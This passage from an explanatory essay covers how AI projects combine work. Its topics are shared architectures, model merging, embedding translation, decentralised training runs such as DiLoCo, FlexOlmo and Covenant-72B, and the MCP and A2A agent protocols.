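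OpenCog, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and colleagues launched in 2008, had no such licence problem because its code was free. It had a common store of knowledge called the AtomSpace, a network of concepts in which each link had a number showing how credible it was. Different groups could write programs for logical reasoning, learning or directing attention, all of which would read from the store and add to it. Goertzel hoped that each program would help the others when they got stuck.

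The plan made the store's format a design rule in Clark and Baldwin's sense, which made it hard to change, but Goertzel and his colleagues eventually decided they had to. In a 2023 paper, 15 years into the project, they introduced OpenCog Hyperon, which they described as a mostly ground-up redesign centred on a new programming language. OpenCog had given independent programmers a common platform, but none of the leading language models came out of it.

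Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom tried to get agreement on a design before anyone wrote common code. All three had worked for decades on cognitive architectures, programs meant to reproduce the fixed structure of the human mind. *A Standard Model of the Mind* (2017) compares their systems, Soar, ACT-R and Sigma, and sets out what they have in common. The shared design, now known as the Common Model of Cognition, has a working memory at the centre, surrounded by separate long-term memories for facts and skills and modules for perception and movement. In the model, the mind works in cycles of about 50 milliseconds and selects a single action in each, which may be internal, such as recalling a fact.

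Researchers could use the Common Model to identify which part of the mind a piece of work addressed and to compare results across laboratories. Stocco and colleagues tested it in 2021 on brain scans of 200 people doing seven kinds of task. They matched each component to a brain region and compared the predicted connections with those of six rival models. The Common Model fitted best on every task. This is good evidence for it as an outline of the brain, but little evidence about whether engineers can combine parts. Two groups can both follow the model and still write incompatible memory modules, because it does not specify the format of the messages.

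The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese non-profit founded in 2015, divided its work by brain region. Hiroshi Yamakawa, who led it, explained the method in a 2021 paper. One group draws up a reference architecture, which shows the regions of the brain, the connections between them and a proposed function for each. Other groups each write software for one region. Because they all follow the same architecture, their modules should fit together, and a better model of the hippocampus could replace an earlier one.

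This is close to what Parnas recommended, though evolution made the first set of design decisions. Anatomy shows which regions exchange signals but not what the signals mean, so Yamakawa had to add a step. In it, researchers propose a function for each part, break it down until it matches the known connections, and reject proposals that conflict with evidence from neuroscience. Groups have applied the method to individual regions, including the hippocampus. The hardest test of the interfaces would be running a full set of independently written modules as one working mind, and published work is still far from that.

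### How neural networks changed the argument

While these projects were trying to agree on an architecture, most of the field converged on one without a plan. By the early 2020s nearly all leading systems were neural networks, and most used a design called the transformer. In 2023 an online essay, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, compared the predictions in the debate with what had happened since. It favoured Yudkowsky on Cyc, because language models had overtaken it without using its knowledge, and Hanson on whether systems could exchange learned content and whether improvements would spread from one project to another.

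Hanson was clearly right about convergence. Someone who finds a better way to build a transformer can use it for text, speech or images, and so can a competitor who learns of it. Whether learned content can be moved between systems is a harder question, and the answer depends on how developers try to move it.

One method is to reuse an encoder, a network that turns an input such as a photograph into a list of numbers describing its features. A group can take an encoder that somebody else trained on millions of photographs and add a small network of its own to recognise, say, diseased leaves. The small network needs far fewer examples because the encoder has already learned to pick out edges, textures and shapes.

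Developers can also use a small adapter to connect two large networks. LLaVA, a 2023 system that answers questions about pictures, combined an image encoder from OpenAI with Vicuna, a language model that another group had made from Meta's Llama. The encoder represented each patch of a picture as 1,024 numbers, while the larger version of Vicuna took 5,120 numbers as input for each word. LLaVA's developers joined the two with a table of 1,024 × 5,120 weights, or about 5 million, compared with 13 billion in the language model. They first trained only this table, on about 600,000 captioned pictures, and then trained the table and the language model together to follow instructions.

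LLaVA shows that a third group can combine parts from two companies that never planned to work together. But the connection is fragile by Parnas's standards, because it depends on the inner workings of both parts. If OpenAI trained the encoder again from a different starting point, the same features would be represented by different numbers, and the developers would need a new table. The developers could rely on the encoder because OpenAI had published a fixed copy, but the leading labs don't publish copies of their best models. A group that uses another group's network also takes on any hidden faults or deliberate traps in it.

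A more direct way to combine two networks is to average their weights. This fails for most pairs because the order of the neurons in a network is arbitrary. For example, two tiny networks might each have one neuron for vertical edges and one for horizontal edges, but in opposite orders. The first has the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second has (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both work equally well, but averaging them gives both neurons the weights (0.5, 0.5), so neither can tell a vertical edge from a horizontal one. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000 × 999 × 998 × … × 1 possible orders, and two separately trained networks will almost never end up with the same one.

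This problem usually doesn't arise when two groups start from the same pretrained model and each trains its copy a little further, because the neurons mostly keep their places and roles. In *Model soups* (2022), Wortsman and colleagues averaged many versions of one image model that they had fine-tuned with different settings. The average was often more accurate than the best single version, and running it took no more computation than running one model. Their largest averaged model correctly classified 90.94 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, which was a record at the time.

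The versions can also have different skills. Ilharco and colleagues, in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), subtracted a base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned copy to find what the extra training had changed. They then added the changes from several copies to the base:

combined model = base + λ × [(copy A − base) + (copy B − base)]

The number λ controls the strength of the changes. With two image tasks, the combined model was nearly as good at each task as the copy specialised for it, but it lost more accuracy as the researchers added tasks. Different data owners can use related methods to contribute modules to one model. This comes close to the trade in skills that Hanson imagined, though only among groups that start from the same base model.

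Researchers have had limited success combining models that lack a common ancestor. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, reordered the neurons of one network to match those of another before averaging their weights. The average of two separately trained image networks then performed about as well as the originals. However, the networks had to be very wide, and they had the same shape and task. Language models from different labs usually differ in number of layers, width and how they divide text into pieces, so many of their weights have no counterparts to average.

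The discussion under the 2023 essay centred on these limits. One reader was surprised that Hanson had won the point on learned content, because two language models seemed barely able to learn from each other except by training on each other's outputs. Another noted that developers mostly train new models without reusing old ones, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. A third replied that averaging also works for language models if they share a starting point and the early part of their training. The first reader answered that this condition rules out the vast majority of pairs.

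Another commenter suggested that the reason might be a lack of demand, since most language models learn from very similar text and joining two of them would add little. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* also drew the objection that its author had read predictions into Hanson's posts that Hanson would not have accepted.

The essay gives Hanson too much credit on learned content. Averaging works within families of related models, which was one of the exceptions Yudkowsky made in 2008. Outside those families, developers often use distillation, which is close to his prediction that builders would take some examples and do the learning again. But he treated design differences as the main obstacle to trade and gave little weight to the chance that they would shrink. Adapters such as LLaVA's also turned out to be far cheaper than his account of the translation problem suggested.

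### How similar the insides of different models are

Adapters between separately trained models would be easier to make if the models arranged their knowledge in similar ways. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella and colleagues (2022) gave two networks the same set of reference examples. Within each network, they then described every new item by how similar its internal representation was to those of the references, instead of using that representation directly.

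If a network represents an item x as a list of numbers e(x), and the reference examples are a₁ to aₖ, the new description is

r(x) = [cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(aₖ))]

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as directions in space. Suppose one network's arrangement is the same as another's but rotated. The individual numbers will differ, but the angles will not, so both networks give the same description. Moschella and colleagues could then join the first half of one network to the second half of another without further training, as long as both had used these descriptions from the start. The reference examples serve as an interface, and the two groups have to agree on them in advance.

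Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models are becoming more alike as they improve, because they are all learning about the same world. To compare a vision model with a language model, they used captioned pictures. For each picture, they listed the pictures that the vision model placed closest to it and the captions that the language model placed closest to its caption, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. Better language models matched the vision models more closely. But the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers could not tell how much of the gap was noise and how much was a real difference.

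Models that handle the same kind of data have more in common. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang, Shmatikov and Morris (2025) trained a translator between two models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They did not give it any text that both models had processed. For some pairs of models, the translated embeddings had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Yudkowsky had assumed that two systems would need at least one shared experience to begin translating, but in this case the overall shape of the data was enough.

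A second model can use an embedding from the first to learn roughly what a document is about, but the embedding doesn't transfer the first model's skills, such as how it would prove a theorem from that document. When labs want one system to use another's skills, they can have it send the other a request in ordinary language and read the reply. Text is slower than passing numbers directly and loses some information, but it keeps both systems' internals hidden, and either lab can replace its model without the other having to rebuild anything.

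## Training one model across several organisations

Organisations could train one model together instead of connecting finished models. Each would contribute computers or data, and nobody would need an adapter at the end. The first difficulty is how much data the computers have to exchange during training.

### Why training needs machines close together

The simplest way to share a training run is data parallelism, in which each group of processors has a full copy of the model and its own portion of the training text. At every step, each group processes a small batch of text and calculates a gradient, which lists how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors. The groups then average their gradients and make the same changes to every copy, so the copies stay identical. A long training run can repeat this step hundreds of thousands of times.

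A gradient contains one number for each weight, so it is as large as the model. For a model with 10 billion weights at 2 bytes each, that is 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits. Over a link of 1 gigabit per second, a good office connection, one exchange takes 160 seconds. The calculations for a step take only about 0.8 seconds at this size, according to the Google study *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025). Two sites joined by such a link would spend over 99 per cent of their time waiting. At 400 gigabits per second, which is more typical of a data centre, the exchange takes 0.4 seconds.

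The problem is worse for larger models and home connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculated that training a model with 671 billion weights this way would take about 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed.

### Exchanging updates less often

The best-known solution is to let each site train alone for a while between exchanges. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind whose title is short for "distributed low-communication", used this procedure:

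1. Every site starts with the same model and its own portion of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for H steps, using an ordinary optimiser, the program that turns gradients into changes to the weights.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with and sends out the difference.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. A second, "outer" optimiser uses the average to update the shared model, and every site begins the next round from the result.

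If θ is the shared model at the start of a round and θ₁ to θₖ are the copies that k sites have at the end, then

Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + … + (θ − θₖ)] / k

new θ = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)

The simplest outer optimiser subtracts Δ from θ, which gives the plain average of the sites' weights. Averaging works here because all the copies started the round from the same weights. Douillard and colleagues got better results with momentum, which also moves each weight in the direction it moved in earlier rounds. Suppose a weight starts a round at 1.0 and two sites move it to 1.1 and 1.3. Plain averaging sets it to 1.2, but if it has been rising for several rounds, momentum sets it a little higher.

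Each exchange in the earlier example still takes 160 seconds, but with H = 500 the sites need only one every 500 steps, which adds an average of 0.32 seconds per step. They compute for 400 seconds and then wait for 160, so they are computing 71 per cent of the time.

Douillard and colleagues tested the method with eight sites, H = 500 and a model of 150 million weights. They measured quality by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words over which a model's prediction of the next word is spread, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for an ordinary run that used the same computing and data but exchanged updates at every step. Another ordinary run used the same amount of data in smaller batches, with eight times as many sequential updates. It reached 14.72 but took eight times as long.

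The results were only slightly worse when the sites exchanged updates less often, with perplexity 2.9 per cent higher when they did so every 1,000 steps instead of every 50. The method also worked about as well when each site had a different kind of text, which is encouraging for organisations that want to contribute their own data. But the largest model tested had only 400 million weights.

Charles and colleagues extended the tests to a model with 10 billion weights, with an exchange every 30 steps. The table shows the difference in loss, a measure of prediction errors, between this model and one trained in the ordinary way on the same amount of text.

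| Weights in the model | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Adding sites makes the model worse, but the penalty shrinks as the model grows, and with two sites it disappears. Even a small increase in loss can take a lot of computing to offset, however, because loss falls slowly as computing increases. In the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, loss is proportional to N^−0.095, where N is the number of weights. Computing is proportional to N², because a larger model is also trained on more text. Offsetting a 1 per cent increase in loss therefore takes 1.01^(2/0.095), or about 1.23, times as much computing. By this conversion, splitting the 10-billion-weight model across four sites requires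 about 6 per cent more computing to reach the same loss, and splitting the 2.4-billion-weight model across eight requires about 26 per cent more.

Epoch AI has a higher estimate, about 1.5 times as much computing for eight sites as for one, because its single-site baseline also used DiLoCo's outer optimiser. It extrapolated that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as one. A few large partners would therefore lose much less computing than many volunteers would.

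Large partners could also afford faster links. In Charles and colleagues' simulation of a model with 671 billion weights, keeping the processors busy 95 per cent of the time takes a link of 687 gigabits per second with ordinary training, and 72 with DiLoCo exchanging every 100 steps. The DiLoCo figure is far beyond a home connection but within reach of a company that owns data centres. Single companies already have a reason to train across several sites, because the largest clusters are outgrowing the power and cooling available at one location. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to join data centres in different regions. Two frontier labs could join their data centres by the same methods, so slow communication does not prevent them from training a model together.

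### Training separate parts and joining them

DiLoCo still requires the sites to agree on every detail of the model and to stay synchronised for months. Organisations need much less contact if each trains a separate part. *Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) begins with a period of shared training, then copies the shared model once for each subject area. It trains each copy on text from its own area, with no communication between copies, and adds the finished copies, called experts, to a collection.

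To predict the next word, the collection gives more influence to the experts that have best predicted the text so far:

P(next word) = w₁ × P₁(next word) + … + wₙ × Pₙ(next word)

Suppose the legal expert assigned the text so far nine times the probability that the medical expert did. If both subjects were equally likely beforehand, the weights w are 0.9 for the legal expert and 0.1 for the medical one. If the legal expert then assigns "plaintiff" a probability of 0.5 and the medical expert assigns it 0.01, the combined probability is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.451.

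With eight experts of 1.3 billion weights each, the collection had an average perplexity of 14.6 on 16 kinds of text, compared with 16.3 for a single model of 1.3 billion weights trained with the same amount of computing. A collection of 64 experts did about as well as a single model that took 2.5 times as much computing to train. The experts had to specialise for this to work, since copies trained on random portions of the text did poorly together. Running many experts for every word also takes a lot of computing. Li and colleagues could reduce this by using only the most relevant experts, or by averaging them all into one model at a small loss in quality.

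*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) combined the experts more closely, into a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which relates words to one another, and a feedforward part, which processes each word separately. A mixture-of-experts model has several alternative feedforward parts in each layer, and a small component called a router selects which to use for each word. *Branch-Train-MiX* put the experts' feedforward parts side by side, averaged their other weights and then trained the whole model further. Somebody needs access to all the data for this last stage, so the method doesn't work for hospitals, banks or rival labs that can't show each other their files.

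The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, removed this requirement. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) first trained a model of 7 billion weights on public text, which took 512 processors three days. Each data owner then takes a copy of the model and adds a second expert to each layer, which starts as a copy of the public one. The owner trains only the new expert and its router entry on private data, keeping the public expert and the attention parts frozen. Every owner's expert therefore learns to work with the same public model, and so indirectly with the other owners' experts.

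An expert's router entry is a list of numbers, r, that initially describes the average content of the owner's documents. To join the experts, the developers place them side by side and stack their entries into one table. When the model processes a word, represented in a given layer by the list x, the router gives expert i the score

scoreᵢ = rᵢ · x + bᵢ

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. The model runs the four experts with the highest scores and combines their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. The number bᵢ is a small handicap for each private expert. During training, each had to compete only with the public expert, and without the handicap it would claim too many words from the other owners' experts.

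The full model had eight experts and 37 billion weights, of which it used 20 billion for any one word. Its average score on 31 tests was 52.4, compared with 47.6 for a Branch-Train-Merge collection, 42.4 for the public model and 41.8 for the best single-subject model. On programming, it scored 17.2, below the Branch-Train-Merge collection's 24.0. It also needs more computing to run than the public model, which uses 7 billion weights.

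Shi and colleagues tested how keeping the data separate affects performance by comparing a smaller, four-expert version of FlexOlmo with a mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together. FlexOlmo scored 47.8. The unrestricted model scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with the same data, which required twice the computing. FlexOlmo's result depended on the frozen public model. When the researchers trained the experts without it and did no extra router training, the score fell from 46.7 to 38.8. In effect, the public model is an interface, because it fixes what each expert receives and what it must return to the rest of the network.

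An owner can also withdraw its expert. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks. However, the researchers trained all the experts themselves, using material such as news articles, academic papers and Reddit posts in place of private data. The experiment therefore did not test whether seven real owners would agree to use the technique. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) applies a similar approach to post-training.

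### What joint runs have achieved

The largest collaboration so far by number of researchers was BigScience, which the AI company Hugging Face launched in 2021. More than 1,000 volunteers from many countries formed working groups on data, model design, testing and licensing. In 2022 they produced BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights that handled 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. They trained it for about three and a half months on 384 processors in Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. On English tests, BLOOM generally did no better than GPT-3, a model of almost the same size that OpenAI had released two years earlier, though only about 30 per cent of BLOOM's training text was in English.

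BigScience shared the decisions but did the computing in one place. In most later projects, a small team has made the decisions and many participants have supplied the processors. An early volunteer project, described in *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), took 22 days to finish a run that would have taken over three months on a standard server with eight processors. Its organisers approved every participant in advance.

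The company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens (pieces of text slightly shorter than a word). Up to 14 sites took part, with 112 processors between them. They trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent about eight minutes exchanging updates. The resulting model was weak, scoring 32.7 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Meta's Llama 2 7B, a smaller model trained in one data centre on twice as much text, scored 41.7 per cent.

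For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect started with an existing model of 32 billion weights and distributed only the reinforcement learning, using more than 800 machines connected over the internet. This stage is easier to distribute because most of the machines only generate attempted answers, which they can do with a version of the model that is several updates old. Other machines then score the answers and use them to train the model. Epoch AI notes that Prime Intellect then trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a conventional, centralised way.

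Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) took training from scratch much further in *Covenant-72B*. Their model has 72 billion weights and learned from 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable equipment could join or leave during the run, and at least 70 participants contributed. Up to 20 contributed to each round, training for 20 minutes and then exchanging updates in 70 seconds, so they spent about 94.5 per cent of the time training.

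They achieved this by compressing the updates as well as exchanging them less often. Each participant divided its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent took 2 bits for a rough value and 12 bits for its position, so a block needed 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of the usual 4,096 × 32 = 131,072. This made the update 146 times smaller, or about 2 gigabytes instead of 288. Participants carried most of what they hadn't sent over into their next update.

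Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU, compared with 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which was trained centrally on almost twice as much text. Llama scored higher on five of the seven tests, including HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion (84.3 against 80.6). The comparison is loose because the training data and methods also differed, but it shows that training over the internet can produce a sound model of this size. The model was not competitive by 2026, though Clark (2026) wrote in *ImportAI 449* that users would have been pleased with it in 2023 or 2024.

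Two other projects trained, or began to train, larger models. 0G Labs (2026) said in a press release that it had trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025, using technology developed with China Mobile. In March 2026 it began training the model again in public, promising to release the weights. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes an early run of a model with 100 billion weights at about 65 per cent of the speed of an equivalent data centre. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* called this the largest decentralised run yet, but the run used only 48 A100 processors, an older Nvidia design. At the 30 per cent of peak speed that Cruz reports, these processors would need more than four and a half years to process as much text as was used to train Covenant-72B. The run shows that the method can handle a model of that size, but it did not complete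 the training.

The amount of computation is a better measure of a training run's size than the number of weights. A run takes roughly 6 × weights × tokens floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the weights used for each token count. The table applies this rule to the joint runs and compares them with xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model whose training used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate.

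| Run | Weights | Tokens | Where the computing came from | FLOP | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | One supercomputer | 3.9 × 10²³ | 1,300 times as much |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 sites | 6 × 10²² | 8,300 times as much |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70 participants | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,050 times as much |
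| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 machines, mostly consumer-grade | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 times as much |
| Marin (2026) | 23 billion used, of 535 billion | 18 trillion | Donated processors | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 200 times as much |

Marin, the largest of these, relies on computing from a single donor. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the donor is a foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife Lori, and pretraining was due to finish on 1 December. The foundation gave about five times as much computing as all the participants in Covenant-72B combined. Marin's organisers publish their code, experiments and training logs as they work, and outside researchers can contribute.

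In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the computing used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted that the trends would last that long, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough processors. Later figures support this doubt. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 had some 15 months earlier, a growth rate of roughly fivefold a year, which is only enough to keep pace with frontier models.

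### Hardware, decisions and ownership

With DiLoCo, every site must be able to hold and train the whole model. Participants in Covenant-72B needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, which cost about $50 an hour to rent, according to TAO Daily. This excludes most volunteers, even though anyone may join.

Developers can lower the requirement by dividing the model's layers among the machines, so that each machine runs its own layers and passes the results to the next. These results are much smaller than the model's full weights. The method suits larger models better because doubling the width of the layers doubles the data passed between machines but quadruples the calculation, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time communicating. *Agora* (2026) describes how Pluralis-8B was trained this way for 40 days on machines that could leave without warning. Orion-100B was divided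 into 16 stages, each small enough to fit on a single processor.

Machines of different speeds cause another problem, because in ordinary DiLoCo everyone waits for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, replaces the joint exchange with a central program that collects updates from whichever sites are ready. It waits for a minimum number and, if there is time to spare, a little longer for latecomers. It then weights each site's update by

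tokens processed × (tokens processed / steps taken)

A site that processes twice as many tokens in the same number of steps gets four times the weight. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent breakdowns, a single group of machines did useful work 40 per cent of the time, while 16 independent groups did so 86 per cent of the time. The Google team used only thousands of real chips and simulated the rest. All the real chips belonged to one company, so no one had to negotiate over how much each site's contribution should count.

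A joint run needs one model design, one way of dividing text into tokens and one training schedule, and someone must be able to change the schedule during the run. Separate companies would have to negotiate all of this. During the Covenant-72B run, fewer participants joined than expected, so the team held the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, steady for 13,500 steps before lowering it further. Later, when progress stalled, the team reduced the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65. The team also chose the data and the model, while participants supplied the processors. A scoring program selected which participants' updates to include by comparing the model's errors before and after applying each update, and it penalised participants who seemed not to have trained on their assigned text.

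Volunteers who get paid for their computing may accept such an arrangement, but frontier labs compete on these decisions. To agree on a common recipe, each lab would have to reveal much of its own or accept one that it thinks is worse. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that even the volunteers' network behind Covenant-72B had been through a governance crisis, though it had survived and was planning a run with a trillion weights. FlexOlmo leaves more decisions to each data owner, who chooses and prepares the data in private. But every owner has to accept the public model's design, and would have to train a new expert if the developers replaced that model with a better one.

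Ownership is hard to settle because DiLoCo gives every site a complete copy of the model at the end of each round. A partner could leave just before training ends and keep a nearly finished model that the others had helped pay for. Lidin and colleagues avoided the issue by publishing Covenant-72B under a licence that lets anyone use it, even commercially. Two companies planning to sell their model would need a contract covering early departures, later versions and each side's right to train the model further.

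FlexOlmo gives each data owner a separate part of the model, called an expert, to license or withdraw. Removing an expert takes its data out of the joint model, but doesn't delete copies that others have already downloaded. Some developers want to prevent anyone from obtaining a complete copy. In Pluralis-8B, each machine held only part of the model, and *Unextractable Protocol Models* proposes a way to train and run models without assembling all the weights in one place. The participants would then have to keep cooperating to use the model. That would protect each of them from a partner who wanted to leave with it, but would also let a large enough group shut it down.

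## Protocols that let one lab's system hand tasks to another's

Labs that can't agree on how to train a joint model can still have their finished models do tasks for one another. They do this mostly through AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them act, for example by searching files or running programs, until they finish a task. Agents from different makers need a protocol, an agreed set of rules for their messages. Developers mainly use two protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, connects it to other agents.

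### How an agent uses a tool

Without a common protocol, a company that wanted five AI applications to work with 20 services could need 100 connectors, one for each pair. With MCP, each application and each service needs only one, or 25 in all.

The application acts as a client and the service as a server. *Tools* (2026), part of the official Model Context Protocol specification, describes their exchange. The client first requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for the information the tool needs. A weather service might offer a tool called "get_weather" that needs a location.

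The client passes this list to the model, which decides whether any of the tools would help. If so, the client sends a call with the tool's name and the location "New York", and the server returns a result such as "72°F, partly cloudy". If the call can't work, for example because the flight date is in the past, the server returns an explanation so that the model can correct the call and try again.

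The server may have a database, a calculator or another lab's model behind it, and the client uses them all in the same way. Since July 2026, servers have not had to remember earlier requests. When a job takes several steps, such as filling a shopping basket, the server issues a reference number for it and the model includes that number in each later call. Any of the service's computers can then answer, which makes heavy traffic easier to handle.

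### How an agent delegates to another agent

A tool call suits a request that the client can specify completely in advance. A2A is for work that may take hours, require further questions or leave the method to the other agent. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains the protocol's four elements. An agent card describes what an agent can do and how to reach it. A message carries text, files or data. A task is a piece of work with an ID and a status, and an artifact is what the task produces. The delegating agent learns nothing about the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan, which is Parnas's information hiding applied to a whole AI system.

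Suppose a lab's research agent wants an independent measurement of how well a new model answers questions about computer security. An evaluation company has 200 private questions on the subject and an agent that runs tests for clients. The exchange could go like this:

1. The lab's agent downloads the company's agent card from a standard address on the company's website. The card lists a security evaluation among the agent's skills. It also carries a digital signature, which the lab's agent checks to confirm that the card is genuine.
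2. The lab's agent sends a message asking for a test of the new model on all 200 questions, with one attempt at each, and for a report with the score and the marked answers.
3. The company's agent replies with a task number and the status "submitted", which soon changes to "working".
4. The company's agent needs permission to use the model, so it changes the status to "authentication required". The lab issues a temporary key that allows 200 requests, and the status returns to "working".
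5. Inside the company, the agent uses MCP. It lists the tools on the company's test server, calls the one that runs the security questions and receives the marks. The lab sees none of this.
6. Meanwhile, the lab's agent can ask for the status at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or give the company an address to notify.
7. The company's agent sends an artifact, a report showing 142 correct answers out of 200, and changes the status to "completed". If the lab wants another test, its agent has to start a new task, because A2A rejects messages to a finished one.

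The lab gets its measurement without handing over the model's weights, and the company does the work without handing over its questions.

Companies already use A2A for simpler jobs. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes how Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, hands long-running tasks to agents inside other companies' apps. Tencent's WeChat is adding a similar connection so that phone assistants can start messages and calls.

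### How rivals came to share the standards

Anthropic published MCP for anyone to use, and OpenAI adopted it in March 2025. In June Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software such as the Linux operating system. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Cisco, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined as founding organisations. That August IBM merged its own protocol for the same purpose into A2A.

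In December 2025 the Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) to look after several such projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded it together. Anthropic donated MCP, OpenAI donated AGENTS.md (a format for instructions to coding agents), and Block donated goose, an agent program. All three companies are members at the highest level, along with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Bloomberg and Cloudflare. A2A moved to the foundation in August 2026.

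The Agentic AI Foundation had fewer than 40 members at its launch (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). By 22 October 2026 it had 305, including Ant Group, Royal Bank of Canada and the US government's standards institute, NIST (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Alibaba, Visa, Stanford University and the physics laboratory CERN had joined over the summer (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members*, 2026).

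David Nalley of AWS chairs the governing board. When Anthropic donated MCP, its maintainers said the board would handle budgets, membership and the admission of new projects, while each project would keep control of its own technical direction. A technical steering committee has since approved a policy under which projects pass through three stages, Growth, Impact and Emeritus, and A2A entered at Growth. Competitors also write parts of each other's protocols. For instance, AWS contributed the extension that lets MCP servers run long tasks, according to a statement MCP's maintainers published with their July release (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

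MCP is by far the more widely used of the two protocols. Its software kits get more than 700 million downloads a month, up from about 90 million a year earlier, according to Faisal's *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (2026). Download counts exaggerate the number of users, because automated systems often download the same software again each time they build a program. Actual use has also grown quickly. ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). OpenAI was adding more MCP connections to ChatGPT at the time, and the foundation did not give the underlying call counts.

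More than 150 organisations back A2A, and Google, Microsoft and AWS have built it into their cloud services. But in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, Rijo (2026) counted only five users among 22 AI firms in November. The companies have therefore gone much further in sharing tools than in letting their agents delegate to each other.

### Why they agreed on messages and not on models

Nalley, in *The foundation for agentic AI interoperability*, a set of slides for developers, summed up the foundation's scope as "Not models. Protocols. Tooling. Standards." Rivals can accept this scope because a lab's model becomes more useful as it gains access to more tools, and a toolmaker is more likely to build a connector that works with every lab's model than one for a single lab. Protocol messages also contain little that a paying customer couldn't already see, whereas sharing weights or training methods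 would give competitors what a lab's customers pay for.

Labs give up some of their power to lock customers in when they adopt common protocols, which, as Axios points out, help customers mix providers and choose them by price or performance. But a lab that refused to adopt them would cut its own customers off from tools that work with everyone else's models. Rao Surapaneni, a vice-president at Google Cloud, told Axios that Google designed A2A on the assumption that customers would use agents from several providers.

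Control of the standard was a separate problem, because if Google alone could change A2A, Microsoft's and AWS's products would depend on a competitor's decisions. Putting a neutral foundation in charge reduces that risk, and the labs give up little because they can still compete on everything the protocols don't cover.

### What delegation needs besides a message format

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that a delegator not only splits up a job and sends out the parts, but also transfers authority and responsibility, and so needs a reason to trust whoever receives them. An agent may do a task itself, give it to a sub-agent it knows fully, use an outside agent it already trusts, or try a new one. These options differ in cost and in how likely they are to go wrong.

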